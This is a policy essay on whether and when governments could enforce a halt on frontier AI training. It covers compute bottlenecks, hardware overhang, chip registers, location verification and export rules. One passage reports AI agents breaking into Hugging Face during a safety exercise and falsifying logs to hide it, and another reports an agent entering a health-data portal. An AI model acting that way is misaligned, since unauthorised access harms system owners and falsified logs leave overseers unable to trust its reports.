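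Companies' own figures suggest that AI now does much more of the work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

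More code does not mean equally more research. METR (2026) set out a method for estimating what extra code from Anthropic's researchers is worth. In its simplest version, research output is

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β)

where *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is everything else that research requires, and β is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If they spent half their time coding and AI multiplied the code by ten while the rest stayed the same, research output would rise only about 3.2-fold.

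Chips for experiments could be a tighter limit. Automated AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* compares the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. Software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests that AI systems working on AI could more than offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates such an explosion with compute held constant and research labour growing in step with software.

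The result depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this with a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour, *K* is compute, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. *Y*, *L* and *K* all start at 1, and the essay uses ρ = −0.2 as an example. With compute fixed, a hundred times as much labour then makes progress about six times as fast, and even unlimited labour cannot make it more than 32 times as fast. That limit would be 4 times if ρ were −0.5 and about 1,000 times if it were −0.1. Nobody knows ρ well enough to choose between these values.

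In this formula the ceiling falls in proportion to compute. If a halt left a secret project with a hundredth of the compute that a leading company uses for research, the 32-fold ceiling would fall to 0.32, so even with unlimited AI labour the project would move at less than a third of today's pace. With ρ at −0.1, the same project could still go up to about ten times as fast as companies do now. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments. Control over chips would therefore limit automated research, but governments could not count on that limit being low enough.

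### What happens when the halt ends

Some critics think slowing AI would make it more dangerous later. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that a realistic pause would create an overhang of better chips, because it would restrict training and software but not hardware. She assumes that the performance a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Once the pause ended, she argues, researchers would have little time to find and correct a model's faults before a much stronger one appeared. She also expects a pause to hold back safety research, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models.

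Belrose considers a worldwide pause very unlikely and thinks enforcing one would greatly increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. If only some countries paused, she expects that illegal projects would rent chips in the others and that enforcement would get harder as hardware got cheaper.

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the version published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suggested that AI might differ because it may be limited by compute, which will get cheaper during a pause anyway, while most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself. Other defenders of a pause expect chip makers to invest less if AI companies can no longer train larger models. That effect could be small if demand for running existing models stayed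 high.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research into better AI chips and let its leading states cap how many are made each year. It sets no date for the restrictions to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and perhaps then allowing a single project under global monitoring.

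The progress that accumulates during a halt would depend on which kinds of research continue. The table compares what the same money could achieve after a ten-year halt, using Belrose's rate of hardware improvement and a threefold yearly gain from better methods.

| What improves during the halt | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips only | 16 | 1 | 16 |
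| Chips, and methods at half speed | 16 | 240 | About 3,900 |
| Chips, and methods at full speed | 16 | 59,000 | About 940,000 |

Without a halt, developers would have made the full gain in the last row gradually, so the concern is how suddenly they would get it. Belrose's argument mainly concerns the second row. A ban on large training runs that did not restrict research would produce a result closer to the last two rows.

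## Whether waiting makes a later halt harder

If governments wait, researchers will publish more efficient training methods and companies will sell more chips. But inspection tools may improve, and a frightening accident may make governments more willing to use them. Barnett's conclusion that monitoring must come before any decision to halt depends on which of these changes have the larger effect.

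### What a delay changes

No government can withdraw a published training method, and chip monitoring would not stop researchers from publishing more. Cheaper training is therefore a direct reason to halt early or to limit research early. It is only an indirect reason to start monitoring early, because after some date monitoring would no longer be enough.

Starting early matters more for chips. A factory can record chips as they leave, but chips sold without a record have to be traced later, which may not be possible. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

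Suppose the world's stock of AI chips, 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, doubled every year, which is slower than it grew in 2025. A register begun then would have to trace 15.7 million chips already sold, and one begun three years later would have to trace about 126 million. In the earlier example, where compute needs fall threefold a year, about 1,500 chips would be enough for the dangerous run after three years. To leave fewer than that unaccounted for, governments could miss at most about one chip in 10,000 with the early register and one in 84,000 with the late one. The real gap would be smaller, because some of the growth would come from faster chips rather than more of them, and the big cloud companies could hand over lists of their chips.

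Political will is harder to predict. An accident could make governments accept inspections they would refuse today, but economies could also come to depend on AI so heavily that voters would reject a halt.

### The case for waiting

Most chips in use today have no built-in licence and no tamper-resistant way to report where they are. A government that imposed a halt now would have to rely on paperwork, inspectors and searches. If the stock doubled each year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it in three years and about 3 per cent in five, and the newer chips could have these features built in. Ansari describes a proposed design that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block disables part of the chip unless an authority renews its licence. On an H100, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the area. Chips like these could let governments enforce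 a halt with far fewer inspectors.

The most advanced training runs will probably stay in very large data centres in the meantime, and governments can already inspect those. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access to data centres can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods and separates those that any state can use without the other side's permission from those that depend on access. Infrared images, for example, can reveal a large undeclared data centre by its heat. If governments suddenly wanted a halt, they could start with the biggest sites and improvise.

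Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept invasive inspections today, but might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Negotiators who tried too early might get a weak agreement, which could become the starting point for every later one.

Rules written early can also become outdated. The EU AI Act's threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP while the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold rise in two years. Ansari notes that the Act lets officials update the number but gives no formula for doing so. The US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025. It never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

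Early controls can weaken the concentrated supply chain that monitoring depends on. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and others in which overly strict export controls speed up the growth of a rival's chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was building its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

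Finally, early monitoring carries a risk even if nobody ever needs a halt. Corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register of everyone who owns a few AI chips, and they would have more chances to do so the longer it existed.

### Whether better chips will arrive unprompted

The case for waiting assumes that somebody will make the better chips. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were also the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls. The new chips would then take another 4 years to become common enough. That makes five and a half to eight years from when work starts in earnest, so governments gain nothing by waiting if it has not started.

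Chip makers have little commercial reason to start building locks into their chips. Few customers would pay extra for a lock on their own hardware, and foreign buyers might go to a competitor. Location checks, which are much easier to build, are an example of this problem.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature only it can produce. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge being sent cannot have come from more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

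American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, when congressional leaders agreed to attach a version of it to the annual defence bill (Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). That version would let companies use inventory monitoring instead of location checks.

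Nvidia changed its position that same week. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Three days later, its chief executive answered senators' questions about export controls. The timing does not prove that Congress caused the change, but a year and a half of voluntary progress had not produced such a requirement.

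The software weakens part of the case for waiting, because it works on chips that customers already own. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an agent on the customer's server that reads operating data and sends it to Nvidia. The agent runs on the H100's generation and the two that followed, though only the newer two can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Governments therefore don't have to wait for a new generation of chips to locate some of the existing ones.

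Nvidia's location software still falls far short of what a halt would require. It covers a little over 100,000 chips, which would be less than 1.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 even if all of them were B200s. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties, and the company has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell an export official which country a chip is in, but an inspector would need to know the building. Anyone hiding a cluster would also leave the software off. Barnett wants chips that stop working without proof of their location,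 which Nvidia has not promised.

### What inspectors could improvise

Governments probably could improvise a halt at the largest sites, because inspectors would know where to go. Ansari rates physical inspection, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records as ready to use now. Programs that classify what a data centre is doing have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against a customer who disguises the work, and waiting alone will not get that research done.

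Once training got cheaper, smaller clusters would be enough for it, and the improvised halt would work less well against them. The closest any government has come to watching such clusters is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.

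The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the US government's measure of chip speed), or about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot escape it by splitting the chips between sites. It can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Exporters must collect records of who owns the data centre's customers.

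The rule would give governments some of the records a halt needs. But its limit of 750 H100s is 47 times the size at which the draft treaty would start registering clusters, and at 40 per cent utilisation that many chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The licence depends on the customer and not on what the chips compute, so an American company could train any model on the same machines. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would cover every customer.

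Governments have also tried to find chips that no data centre reports. The US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers they expose, and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the sponsor's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

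The American example partly eases the worry about fixing the wrong thresholds. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in less than two years, so a bad early rule need not last. Changing a threshold is also easier than reconstructing, in 2030, who bought which chips in 2026. A register that covers too few chips at first can still show where those chips went, whatever training limit governments later choose.

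But the same flexibility means that useful machinery may not survive until governments need it. When the United States rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed a scheme for authorising data centres in advance, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. A government that wants monitoring to be ready in ten years needs a reason to keep paying for it until then. Export controls provide one for now, because American politicians of both parties want to keep advanced chips from China. They could lose interest in the controls if China learned to make its own.

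### Whether danger opens the door to inspectors

Recent incidents are a small test of whether evidence of danger will make governments cooperate. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal the break-in. Australia later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official portal for health data. In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

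The channel would not help anyone find or monitor a chip. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to send a message would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. For the channel to work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

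Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump also said they would create joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but the published accounts mention no inspections or exchange of data-centre locations. The dialogue would at least give the two governments a place to discuss such an exchange.

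Trump said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would keep more chips in one country and make them easier to count, but it might also push other countries to buy chips elsewhere.

So the incidents coincided with more talk between the two governments, but not with more willingness to be inspected. Worse incidents might have more effect, but the evidence most likely to convince a government is a model that has already done serious damage, and a halt on training would come too late to prevent that damage. Waiting for an accident works only if one frightens leaders before the worst models are built.

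Barnett also lists reasons support for a halt might fall. Investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may rely on AI at work or grow attached to it at home, and AI companies have more money to spend on lobbying each year. If more countries develop advanced AI, an agreement between the US and China will cover less of it, and a war between the two would end negotiations.

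Even if political will did grow, that would be a poor reason to postpone the preparations. Governments can change their minds within a week of a disaster and lose interest almost as fast, so a system prepared in advance would let them act while they still wanted to.

### Starting now or in three years

The earlier example shows how much a delay might matter. It began with a dangerous run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and asked how long it would take until 16 unregistered H100s could finish it in a year. Call that time the window, *W*. If governments start building a monitoring system after *D* years and take *B* years to finish it, the system will be useful for

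*W* − *D* − *B*

years before small clusters can get around it. The next table gives the result for a system begun now and, after the slash, for one begun in three years. A one-year build stands for inspectors at large sites and a register of new chips, and assumes that governments already agree. Three years allows for tracing existing chips and negotiating rights of entry. Both figures are guesses. The last two columns use Ansari's range for new chips with built-in controls.

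| Yearly fall in compute needs | Window (years) | 1-year build | 3-year build | 5.5-year build | 8-year build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11.3 | 10.3 / 7.3 | 8.3 / 5.3 | 5.8 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 6.1 / 3.1 | 4.1 / 1.1 | 1.6 / none | none / none |
| 6-fold | 4.4 | 3.4 / 0.4 | 1.4 / none | none / none | none / none |
| 10-fold | 3.4 | 2.4 / none | 0.4 / none | none / none | none / none |

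Delay is decisive when a system begun now would work for a while but one begun later would never work. This happens when the window is longer than the building time but shorter than the building time plus the delay, which is true of four of the sixteen combinations, such as a sixfold yearly fall with a three-year build. In seven others, the delay removes three years of useful life but leaves some. In the remaining five, the delay makes no difference because the system would come too late even if work began today.

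Delay can also be harmless because the system is still ready before a government needs it. If compute needs halved each year, a system that takes one year to build and is begun in three years would be ready in year four. A government that first wanted a halt in year six would have lost nothing by waiting, and would have saved three years of paying for a system it was not using.

The calculation assumes a secret developer who already has the chips and gets the full benefit of every new method. This may make the window look too short and so overstate the case for acting early. But the calculation also assumes that inspectors can find every cluster of more than 16 chips, which may understate that case. If they could reliably find only clusters of 1,000 or more, the window at a threefold fall would shrink from 7.1 years to 3.4. A system that takes a year to set up would then be useful for 2.4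 years if begun now, and would never be useful if begun in three years.

A halt that slowed research would make an early start more valuable. Suppose the enforcement system takes three years to build, governments impose a halt as soon as it is ready, and compute needs fall threefold a year until then and at half that pace afterwards. A system begun now would last 8.2 years, instead of 4.1 without the slowdown, and one begun three years later would last 2.2 years instead of 1.1. The three-year delay would shorten enforcement by six years. This applies only if governments use the system when it is ready, since monitoring alone would not slow research.

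### A line that nobody can see

Nobody knows which row and column of the table apply, so the table can't settle the question. Barnett argues that nobody can know where the point of no return lies.

How much risk waiting adds depends on how uncertain the window's closing date is. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any moment in the next 15 years, and the monitoring system takes three years to build. Work begun now would come too late if the window closed in the first three years, a 20 per cent chance. Work begun in three years would come too late if it closed in the first six, a 40 per cent chance. The delay therefore adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing the option. If the window were equally likely to close at any moment in the next 30 years, the delay would add only 10. Real uncertainty is not spread so evenly, and a government would still have to weigh the added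 risk against the cost of monitoring.

Some of what determines the line can be measured, so the claim that nobody can see it is also too sweeping. Researchers could train the best model they can each year on the same small cluster, using only public methods, and publish the result. Governments would then know what 16 or 750 chips can do, and how fast that is changing. Governments could also count chips, and test whether their inspectors can find a cluster hidden by a friendly team.

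They cannot measure in advance how much compute a dangerous model would need. If the true figure were ten times higher than in the example, the window would be 3.3 years longer at a twofold yearly fall and 1 year longer at a tenfold fall. If it were ten times lower, the window would be shorter by the same amounts. Better measurement would narrow this range, but some uncertainty would remain.

However, some measurements require early action. A government cannot know how many chips are unregistered until it has a register, and it cannot learn how well location checks resist cheating until somebody uses them. The uncertainty is therefore a good reason for the parts of Barnett's programme that collect information and are easy to reverse, but a weaker reason for compulsory licences that let an authority switch off chips remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject such licences because a few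 chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would be able to switch the chips off.

The licences also take longest to build. Governments could pay for the design and testing now and decide later whether to install the controls. If the design were finished within three years, a government that then chose to go ahead would face a four-year roll-out instead of five and a half to eight years of work. If compute needs halved each year, this would leave the controls 4.3 years of useful life, compared with 0.3 to 2.8 years without the early work. If compute needs fell to a third each year, it would leave about six weeks.
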